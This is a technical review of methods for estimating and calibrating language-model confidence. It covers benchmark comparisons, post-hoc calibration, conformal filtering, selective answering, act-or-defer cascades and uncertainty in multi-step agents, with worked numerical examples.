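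How well SteerConf works also depends on how a model reacts to its prompts. On the multiple-choice questions, its ECE was between 0.02 and 0.08 for three of the models but 0.25 for GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang think GPT-5-mini reacts too strongly to the most cautious prompt. A developer could check for this by looking at the confidence each prompt produces.

### Multiple-choice questions

The two leading methods on TruthfulQA rely on knowing the possible answers. T3 has the model write an explanation in favour of each option, then rate the options with all the explanations in view. UF replaces the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and tests whether the model returns to its original choice. UF then combines the result with a measure of how much the model's answers vary when the question is repeated.

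Their lead over simple averaging was only about 0.01, and a method can rank its answers well while getting fewer of them right. With DeepSeek-V3.2, T3 had an AUROC of 0.865, a better ranking than when the model answered once and gave one number. But only 66.0% of T3's answers were right, compared with 81.4% for the single answer, a difference of 77 wrong answers out of 500. One remedy is to keep the model's original answer and use T3 only to score it, though that combination would need its own test.

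Semantic entropy fell to 0.692 on these questions. A model that has learned a common misconception will often repeat it, so many of the errors may have been the same wrong answer each time. COTA, which checks whether the steps in repeated chains of reasoning match, scored 0.502, no better than guessing.

### Probes, search and reviews by other models

The methods that Wang and Zhang tested cannot use token probabilities, internal states or web searches. In 2025, Yaldiz and colleagues used their TruthTorchLM library to compare a wider range of methods, but on two older models, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and biographies of 50 people. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA first, then GPT-4o-mini.

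| Method | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 / 0.852 | 0.834 / 0.840 | 0.677 / 0.640 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 / – | 0.815 / – | 0.651 / – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.699 / 0.735 | 0.682 / 0.681 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 / 0.836 | 0.579 / 0.652 | 0.698 / 0.717 |
| P(True) | 0.727 / 0.772 | 0.654 / 0.833 | 0.670 / 0.658 |
| Google search check | 0.672 / 0.779 | – | – |
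| MultiLLMCollab | 0.632 / 0.778 | 0.689 / 0.933 | 0.681 / 0.671 |

LARS and SAPLMA, which learn from labelled answers, scored highest on short answers, except in mathematics with GPT-4o-mini. On biographies, stated confidence scored highest for both models. This fits the earlier evidence that trained detectors transfer poorly from short answers to long ones.

On trivia, agreement among repeated answers was a better guide than either a web search or reviews by other models. The gap was wide for LLaMA but only about 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini, and it depends on the measure. Yaldiz and colleagues also report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the least certain ones:

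PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

Each A is the area under a curve that shows average quality as the system discards more answers. Discarding answers at random gives a PRR of 0, and discarding them in a perfect order gives 1. For GPT-4o-mini, search checking and semantic entropy both had a PRR of 0.673, although semantic entropy had the higher AUROC. The trivia result covers only one search checker. Agents that read whole documents were much more accurate than simple search checkers on research reports, so a newer agent might do better on trivia too.

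MultiLLMCollab had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.933 on GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematics problems, where semantic entropy scored 0.735. Its reviewers can rework a problem and find the wrong step, whereas semantic entropy only measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. But on LLaMA's answers to the same kind of problem, MultiLLMCollab scored only 0.689, slightly below semantic entropy. A developer therefore can't assume that review by other models will work better than checking whether repeated answers agree.

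The methods scored similarly on biographies. All 15 AUROCs for LLaMA and all 12 for GPT-4o-mini fell between 0.63 and 0.72. Label errors may have narrowed the differences, because the labels came from SAFE, an automatic checker that agreed with people on 84.5% of claims in another test of biographies. If SAFE mislabels 15.5% of claims at random, and true and false claims are equally common, a method with a real AUROC of 0.80 will score 0.71.

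### Short outputs and long ones

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) found that the best method depended on output length. It tested the methods on question answering, translation and summarisation with two small open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The table gives PRR averaged over both models, with outputs from all tasks grouped by length.

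| Output length, characters | Probability of the whole answer | Semantic entropy | Degree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

For very short outputs, the probability of the answer did best and needed no extra samples. For longer outputs, which can be worded in many ways, methods that compare the meanings of several samples did better than answer probability. But the rows differ in task as well as length. The shortest outputs are mostly answers to multiple-choice questions, while the longer ones include translations, summaries and worked mathematics.

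Vashurin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for leaving out the probability of the whole answer as a baseline. Many of these studies compared new methods with token-entropy scores instead, which often do worse. A new method can then look like an advance without beating the whole-answer probability, which the model has already computed.

Which method won also sometimes depended on how the researchers measured quality. They scored translations with COMET, a model built for that task, and with AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another. No method clearly won under COMET, but methods that use entailment to compare samples clearly won under AlignScore. These methods and AlignScore compare meaning in similar ways, so they may share errors. On summaries, a probability-based score called conditional PMI was far ahead when the researchers measured quality by word overlap,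 but Vashurin and colleagues suspect that this lead comes from a flaw in the measure.

They also tested scores for single claims in biographies of 100 famous people. The best was claim-conditioned probability, which considers the other words the model might have written and checks whether they would change the claim's meaning. Uncertainty between two years therefore affects the score much more than uncertainty between "film" and "movie". Claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.74 for Mistral 7B in English, compared with 0.65 for the claim's plain probability and 0.62 for P(True). It also did best in Arabic and Russian and tied with P(True) in Chinese. GPT-4 labeled the claims, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of English claims but only 89% in the other three languages.

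### Exact answers and the effect of reasoning

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, graded long answers with a program instead of judges. Their benchmark, SALT, generates new tasks that each have a single correct long answer, and the program compares every item in a model's answer with the correct one. The six main tasks are two kinds of matrix multiplication, predicting a program's output, deducing facts from logical rules, writing the complement of a DNA sequence, and listing all the words of one kind in a passage. They mainly tested scores based on token probabilities and the models' stated confidence, using more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

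To measure the effect of reasoning, the study compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, where only one model in each pair was trained to reason. It also tested the ordinary models with prompts to reason step by step. Overall, reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78.2% and improved ECE by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.61. Models trained to reason gained more accuracy than prompted ones but lost more of their ability to rank items.

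One possible reason is that the researchers scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A model that has written 135 in its working will give 135 a high probability as its final answer, whether or not it is right. Reasoning may also remove the easy errors and leave those that are hardest to detect. The improvement in ECE doesn't show that the models became better at recognising their errors. A statistical analysis by Amit and colleagues attributed the improvement to higher accuracy and found no significant additional effect of reasoning.

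The main tests don't establish whether agreement among repeated answers suffers in the same way, but they give a developer who switches to a reasoning model a reason to retest the confidence score, even if accuracy has improved.

Scores based on token probabilities ranked items better than stated confidence did, and the sum of the log-probabilities did best. But all the scores were much better at ranking whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, than single items. In comparisons between items from the same answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70. The scores might therefore show which row of a matrix is doubtful without showing which number in it is wrong.

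Combining items from different answers can hide this weakness. Suppose an easy answer has nine true claims and one false one, all scored 0.9, and a hard answer has one true claim and nine false ones, all scored 0.1. AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 claims but 0.50 within each answer, because every claim in an answer has the same score. The same problem could affect the biography tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, who rank claims about all 50 people together, so a method could do well partly by recognising obscure people.

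SALT's strict scoring compares the model's output with the correct answer position by position, so one missing item can make everything after it count as wrong. If the right DNA sequence is TACG and the model writes TCG, only the T counts as correct, even though high confidence in the C and the G may have been justified. Amit and colleagues found that allowing for such shifts changed the results on some tasks, but they kept the strict version because position matters to someone using the output.

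They also examined how errors spread on the DNA task by changing parts of a model's earlier output and having it write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct letter more than fixing errors raised it. The accuracy of the whole earlier output mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. So if a checker finds an error early in a long output, there is reason to trust the rest less, even where the model's confidence remains high.

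SALT measures calculation and careful copying, and its results may not carry over to factual questions. Its ranking of confidence scores correlated at 0.68 with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

### The best method by task and cost

The table lists the leading methods in these studies. The numbers in the last column come from different models and labels, so they cannot be compared across rows.

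| Task | Access | Cost | Best method tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, with labelled examples | token probabilities | one answer and a small trained model | LARS | AUROC 0.85–0.86 |
| Open questions, one request | text | one answer | full distribution of stated confidence | AUROC 0.77 |
| Open questions, several requests | text | five answers | SteerConf or averaged full distribution | AUROC 0.83 |
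| Multiple choice | text | an explanation for each option and a rating | T3, with UF almost level | AUROC 0.86 |
| Very short outputs, small open models | token probabilities | one answer | probability of the answer | PRR 0.71 |
| School mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | text | reviews by other models | MultiLLMCollab | AUROC 0.93 |
| School mathematics, LLaMA-3 8B | token probabilities | one answer and a small trained model | LARS | AUROC 0.83 |
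| Outputs of 139–210 characters, small open models | text | several answers | degree score | PRR 0.78 |
| Claims in biographies | text | extra requests for each claim | stated confidence | AUROC 0.70–0.72 |
| Claims in English biographies, Mistral 7B | token probabilities | one answer and comparisons of alternative words | claim-conditioned probability | AUROC 0.74 |

For someone who has access only to a model's text, averaging a stated distribution over five answers is a sensible default for short open questions. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods in the largest comparison and needs no labels. The case for averaging is weaker with a model like GPT-5-mini, where one request did as well. In mathematics, independent checking is worth testing first because it can reveal errors that the model repeats.

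Yaldiz and colleagues also recommend comparing methods on examples from the intended task, because the best method for factual questions may do poorly on mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence, for example, had an AUROC of 0.836 on trivia and 0.652 on mathematics.

### What can distort a comparison

Label errors can favour a method when the same factor, such as answer length, affects both the errors and the method's score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that word-overlap measures overstate how well detectors work, and that detectors score much lower when a model judge supplies the labels. It also found that length alone could match complex methods, but length came last under model judges in the tests by Santilli and colleagues. How well length performs probably depends on the models and questions, so it is worth including as a baseline in any test.

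The choice of correctness measure can also make a method look better than it is. According to Santilli and colleagues, one overlap measure scores an answer only by how much of the reference appears in it. An answer that lists several guesses can then count as correct because one of them matches. A method that gives such lists high confidence would appear to rank answers well, although a user would not know which guess to believe.

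Contamination can raise AUROC if a model has memorised some of the test answers. Suppose it has memorised half of the questions it gets right and is more confident in those answers than in any false one. If AUROC is 0.70 for the rest, the test as a whole gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85.

A user with new questions would get 0.70. TriviaQA, GSM8K and TruthfulQA have been public for years, so their questions may be in the training data of the models these studies test. SALT avoids this problem by generating new tasks.

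Unequal computing budgets complicate the results further. Collab uses ten agents while a stated confidence needs only one answer, so a higher AUROC doesn't make Collab a better use of computation. Giving every method five samples also affects the comparison. Five answers allow only seven combinations of group sizes, from all the same to all different, so the discrete version of semantic entropy that Wang and Zhang used has only seven possible values. Many true answers will therefore tie with false ones, and AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. Ten answers, the number used in the original study of semantic entropy, allow 42 combinations.

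Wang and Zhang found that methods based on disagreement generally improved with more samples, while stated confidence fluctuated without steadily improving. Comparing methods with five samples may therefore exaggerate the advantage of averaged stated confidence. It would be fairer to plot each method's AUROC against the tokens it uses, including those that other models use to review or compare answers.

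Methods can also differ in which answers they score. Wang and Zhang gave all the disagreement-based methods the same low-temperature answer to score, but the method that averages stated confidence selects an answer from the samples. Suppose the low-temperature answer is 1980 and all five samples are 1975. Semantic entropy is then zero, so 1980 gets full confidence, while the averaging method would select 1975. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two approaches. Scoring the same set of answers with both would show which ranks them better, and a separate test could show which produces better answers.

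A low score may also reflect a weak version of a method. Wang and Zhang took their prompts for all forms of stated confidence from the paper that introduced the full distribution, which may have helped that form. They also simplified DiNCo by asking for five candidate answers in a single prompt. The original version gets its candidates differently, so 0.817 may not be the best score the method can achieve. In TruthTorchLM, a stronger reviewer or better search queries could likewise change where the search checker and MultiLLMCollab rank.

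## How can a score be turned into a probability and a decision?

A method can rank answers well without making clear what a score of 0.9 means. To decide whether to rely on an answer, a user needs the probability that it is true and some idea of how bad a mistake would be. Post-hoc calibration provides the probability. A developer labels some of the model's answers true or false, then fits a function that converts raw scores into probabilities, leaving the language model unchanged.

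### Fitting a curve to labelled answers

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T:

p′ = σ(ln[p / (1 − p)] / T), where σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a score of 0.9 and 75 of them are right. The log-odds of 0.9 are ln 9, which is twice the log-odds of 0.75 (ln 3), so the developer divides the log-odds by T = 2. The same T turns 0.99 into 0.91, 0.8 into 0.67 and 0.6 into 0.55. When the scores vary, the developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average logarithmic penalty on the labelled answers.

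A single number can't correct every error. Temperature scaling leaves 0.5 where it is and can't move 0.6 below one half, even if only 30% of the answers scored 0.6 are right. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use beta calibration, which has three numbers to fit:

p′ = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c).

Setting a = b = 1/T and c = 0 gives temperature scaling. The constant c lets the curve map a score of 0.5 to a probability above or below 0.5.

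Isotonic regression maps scores to probabilities without a fixed formula, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. For example, suppose five answers have scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first and third are false. The false answer at 0.7 scored higher than the true one at 0.6, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5, the fraction of the two that are true. The score 0.3 becomes 0, and 0.8 and 0.9 become 1. That 0 and that 1 are unreliable because they are based on only one and two answers, respectively. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but it needs many more labeled answers than temperature scaling.

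All these curves estimate how often answers with a given score are true among the labelled questions. That share can be different on other questions, even if the score separates true answers from false ones equally well. Suppose 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones get a high score. If 70% of all answers are true, an answer with a high score has a 90% chance of being true (0.56 / 0.62). On harder questions, where only 30% of answers are true, the chance falls to 63% (0.24 / 0.38), but a curve fitted on the easier questions would still give 90%.

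### Truth AnChoring

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present a post-hoc calibration method called Truth AnChoring in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. A small neural network converts one raw score into a probability. They trained the network with the logarithmic penalty plus a term that rewards ranking true answers above false ones. They applied the method to ten scores, including token probabilities, stated confidence and semantic entropy, on five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

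The table gives the average ECE over the ten scores for Ministral 3 8B. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains questions about obscure people and things.

| Network trained on | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on SciQ | ECE on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (raw scores) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

A mapping learned from another dataset was better than none, but on SciQ and PopQA the wrong training set could double or triple the error. The raw scores are also easy to improve on, because several were never meant as probabilities. Srey and colleagues compare their method with CUE, a corrector that also takes the text as input. A comparison with temperature scaling or isotonic regression would show whether the neural network is needed.

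With only 32 labels, ECE fell by 0.13 on TriviaQA and 0.22 on SciQ, compared with 0.17 and 0.27 with all the labels, but the small gains in AUROC disappeared. A low ECE is weak evidence that the method tolerates wrong labels. When the researchers corrupted half of the TriviaQA labels, ECE fell by 0.23, more than with clean labels. If corrupting a label means flipping it, those labels carry no information about truth, and the network can do little except give every answer, true or false, about the same probability. On SciQ, corrupting half the labels lowered AUROC by 0.15. With 30% corrupted, AUROC still improved by 0.04, which is better evidence that the method can use imperfect labels.

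No mapping can add information that the score lacks. Srey and colleagues prove that if a share p of answers is true and the score S carries I(C, S) nats of information about correctness C, then

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √(I(C, S) / [2p(1 − p)]).

If half the answers are true and a score carries 0.01 nats of information about which ones, its AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. A mapping can help a score that tends to rank false answers above true ones. On SciQ, a mapping raised the AUROC of one score based on Ministral's internal states from 0.349 to 0.651, exactly as reversing the score would. Much of the average gain in AUROC came from such cases, including semantic entropy, whose raw AUROC with Qwen3 4B on trivia was 0.50. Wang and Zhang measured 0.77 for semantic entropy with a Qwen3 model of that size on open questions, so the 0.50 may reflect how this study computed it.

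### Combining several scores

A developer with labelled answers can also fit a combination of scores. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, take a weighted average and count an answer as false if it falls below a cut-off. The candidate scores were agreement among samples, token probabilities and verdicts from model judges. They tuned the weights and the cut-off on labelled answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now long out of date, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows results for Gemini as F1, a measure that balances wrongly accepted answers against wrongly rejected ones.

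| Dataset | Best single score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that the weighted average typically beats its component scores. It beat most of them, but it clearly beat the best one only on GSM8K. However, the best single score differed between datasets and was identified only from the results. The practical benefit of the weighted average is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which score will perform best, although a developer with enough labels to tune the weights could also use them to find the best single score.

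Combining scores that rely on the same evidence produces overconfidence. If two models each give an answer a confidence of 0.8, adding the log-odds gives 0.94, which is too high unless their evidence is independent. Elahi and colleagues multiply the summed log-odds by a discount w between 0 and 1, fitted on labelled answers. In this example, a w of 0.7 gives 0.87, and a w of 0.5 gives 0.8, as if the second model added no evidence. They tested 30 pairs of small open models that were given each other's reasoning. Plain addition was overconfident, and the discount improved ECE and the Brier score. The discount doesn't change how answers are ranked, because it is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/w.

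### Answering only some questions

Selective answering means giving an answer when its score is above a cut-off and withholding it otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are false. The five answers from the isotonic example give this risk-coverage curve:

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0% |
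| 0.8 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 40% |

The average risk over the five rows is 0.20, which approximates the area under the curve (lower is better). The curve depends only on the ranking, so temperature scaling leaves it unchanged. Risk needs to be read together with coverage. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, accepting only NQ-Open answers with a score above 0.6 raised Gemini's accuracy from 28% to 63%, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many correct answers the filter withheld.

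To choose a point on the curve, a user has to put a price on errors. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and one with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The rule matches one that Chow derived in 1970, which assigns a loss of 1 to an error and 1 − t to abstaining.

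Most tests set t = 0, which encourages guessing just as a right-or-wrong training reward does. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The model that abstains scores 60 under either grading scheme, while the one that guesses scores 64 under ordinary grading and −44 at t = 0.75. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for false answers won't outweigh the incentive to guess, so the main benchmarks have to change. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. A good model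 should abstain more often as the stated penalty rises, which an examiner can check without asking the model for probabilities.

One objection is that right-or-wrong grading doesn't force a model to hide its doubts. A model can say it is only 20% sure of its best guess and still get full credit if the guess is right. Such grading penalises declining to answer more than admitting uncertainty. But the stated 20% doesn't affect the score, so the grading does nothing to make it accurate. Kalai and colleagues also accept that three outcomes are too few, since some errors are worse than others and a partial answer can be useful. The ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error does in each application, which a general benchmark can't account for. Their argument shows which behaviour the scoring favours, but not how much of current models' false output would disappear if the scoring changed.

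### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction chooses a cut-off that comes with a guarantee, without requiring calibrated scores. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it in 2024 to removing doubtful claims from long answers. The procedure works as follows:

1. Collect n long answers, split each into claims, score every claim and label it true or false.
2. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. Removing every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
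3. Sort the n recorded scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user will accept.
4. In a new answer, remove every claim that scores no higher than this cut-off.

With 19 labelled answers and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 18th score in ascending order. Suppose it is 0.72, and a new answer has four true claims scored from 0.80 to 0.95 and a false one scored 0.60. This cut-off removes only the false claim. A cut-off of 0.88 would also remove some true claims.

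The score of the new answer's highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions among the old scores. It exceeds the 18th old score only in the last two positions, so at least 90% of filtered answers contain no claim that is false by the labeling standard. This guarantee holds even for a useless score, but filtering with one would remove nearly every claim, and an empty answer counts as having no errors.

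The counting argument assumes that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. A new subject, a new model version or users who ask only hard questions can all break this assumption. If it fails, the labelled answers no longer show where to set the cut-off.

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so answers to hard questions can contain errors much more often than the overall figure suggests. For example, if 80% of questions are easy and 98% of their filtered answers are free of errors, the filter can reach 90% overall even if only 58% of the filtered answers to hard questions are free of errors. Separate cut-offs for easy and hard questions would help, but each group then needs its own labels, and users may differ in ways that no grouping captures.

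### Accept, check or defer

Instead of only answering or abstaining, a system with access to a more resource-intensive checker can accept answers with high probabilities, check those with intermediate probabilities and send those with low probabilities to a person. The cut-offs should depend on the resources each option uses and the harm a wrong answer would cause.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $20, a human expert costs $5 and is always right, and an automated check costs $0.50. The check passes 90% of true answers and 20% of false ones, and the expert handles whatever it rejects. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected costs in dollars are:

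- accept: 20(1 − p)
- check: 0.5 + 5[0.1p + 0.8(1 − p)] + 20 × 0.2(1 − p) = 8.5 − 7.5p
- defer: 5

Checking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.47 and 0.92. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, 500 have answers with p = 0.97, 300 with p = 0.75 and 200 with p = 0.30.

| Policy | Total cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $4,600 | 230 |
| Send everything to the expert | $5,000 | 0 |
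| Check everything | $2,725 | 46 |
| Cascade | $2,162.50 | 30 |

The cascade is cheapest, but it depends on well-calibrated scores. If only 85% of the answers rated 0.97 were right, the cascade would cost $1,200 more and let through 60 more errors. The check must also catch errors that the score misses. If the checking model makes the same mistakes as the answering model, it may catch far fewer than 80% of the false answers.

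*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the check that takes more computation is another round of debate. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the labelled debates that most resemble the current one in the models' average confidence in the leading answer and in that answer's margin over the runner-up. It computes the share of those debates that were right, then subtracts an allowance for imperfect resemblance and another for the limited sample. If the result is high enough, the system answers. Otherwise it runs another round, or defers to a person if the fourth round is over.

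This method is meant to give a guarantee for each kind of debate instead of an overall average, which requires extra assumptions and a more cautious bound. With 512 similar debates, the allowance for sampling error alone is 0.08, so the lower bound can't exceed 0.92 even if all 512 were right.

| Dataset | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Error rate if it always answered | Permitted error rate |
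|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 28% | 89% | 24% | 31% |
| MMLU-Pro | 71% | 94% | 16% | 38% |
| ARC-Challenge | 76% | 97% | 5% | 22% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84% | 96% | 8% | 33% |

The last column shows the budget for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Wang and colleagues emphasise that their system used only 9% to 12% of it. But answering every question after the final round would also have stayed within the budget, so the guarantee adds little here. The system's accuracy is more impressive, although a plain cut-off on the models' average confidence, tuned to answer the same share of questions, came within 0.4 percentage points of it on all four datasets. A developer who has labels from the intended task can start with such a cut-off.

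### Uncertainty over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all of them succeed only 36% of the time. But steps are seldom independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. The real chance that both succeed is 0.5 if both need heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails. The correct product uses each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

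Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 0.49, but all 20 were correct in 62% of runs. The product was too low because errors clustered in the same runs, which left more runs without any. In a different experiment with chains of four questions, multiplying the confidence that a model stated at each step gave a product that was too high, because the stated values were too high and multiplication compounded the excess.

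The researchers also had agents estimate at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The table shows the average estimate minus the actual success rate, so positive values mean overconfidence. On HotpotQA, the agents had at most six steps to look up the facts they needed.

| Task | Model | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 32B | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.25 | +0.61 |
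| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5 9B | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models became more overconfident as the runs went on, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 estimates. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that hasn't finished is probably going badly, and the models' estimates didn't fall enough to reflect this. On ALFWorld, a simple model given only the step number ranked Qwen3.5's runs much better than its own estimates did (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.53). For Gemini on HotpotQA, where most runs were short, the step number was useless for ranking runs, and Gemini's stated estimates ranked them better.

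Ordinary recalibration can hide overconfidence at late steps. Isotonic regression on Qwen2.5's pooled estimates cut ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama on ALFWorld, it cut ECE from 0.65 to nearly zero by giving almost every step the same 11% chance of success, which doesn't help identify the runs that will fail. A developer should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps. Guarantees for single steps aren't enough either, because a 1% error rate at each of 20 steps allows an error rate of up to 20% over the whole run.

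The timing of a warning matters as much as the calibration of the score. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth for Llama. Both models stated an average confidence above 0.84 in the action they were about to get wrong. Only 8% to 10% of those runs went on to succeed, so a warning at the end would come too late for most of them. The right cut-off also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Opening the wrong file wastes one step, so an agent can act on a modest probability of being right, but an email to the wrong person can't be undone, which justifies a check even when the agent's confidence is high.
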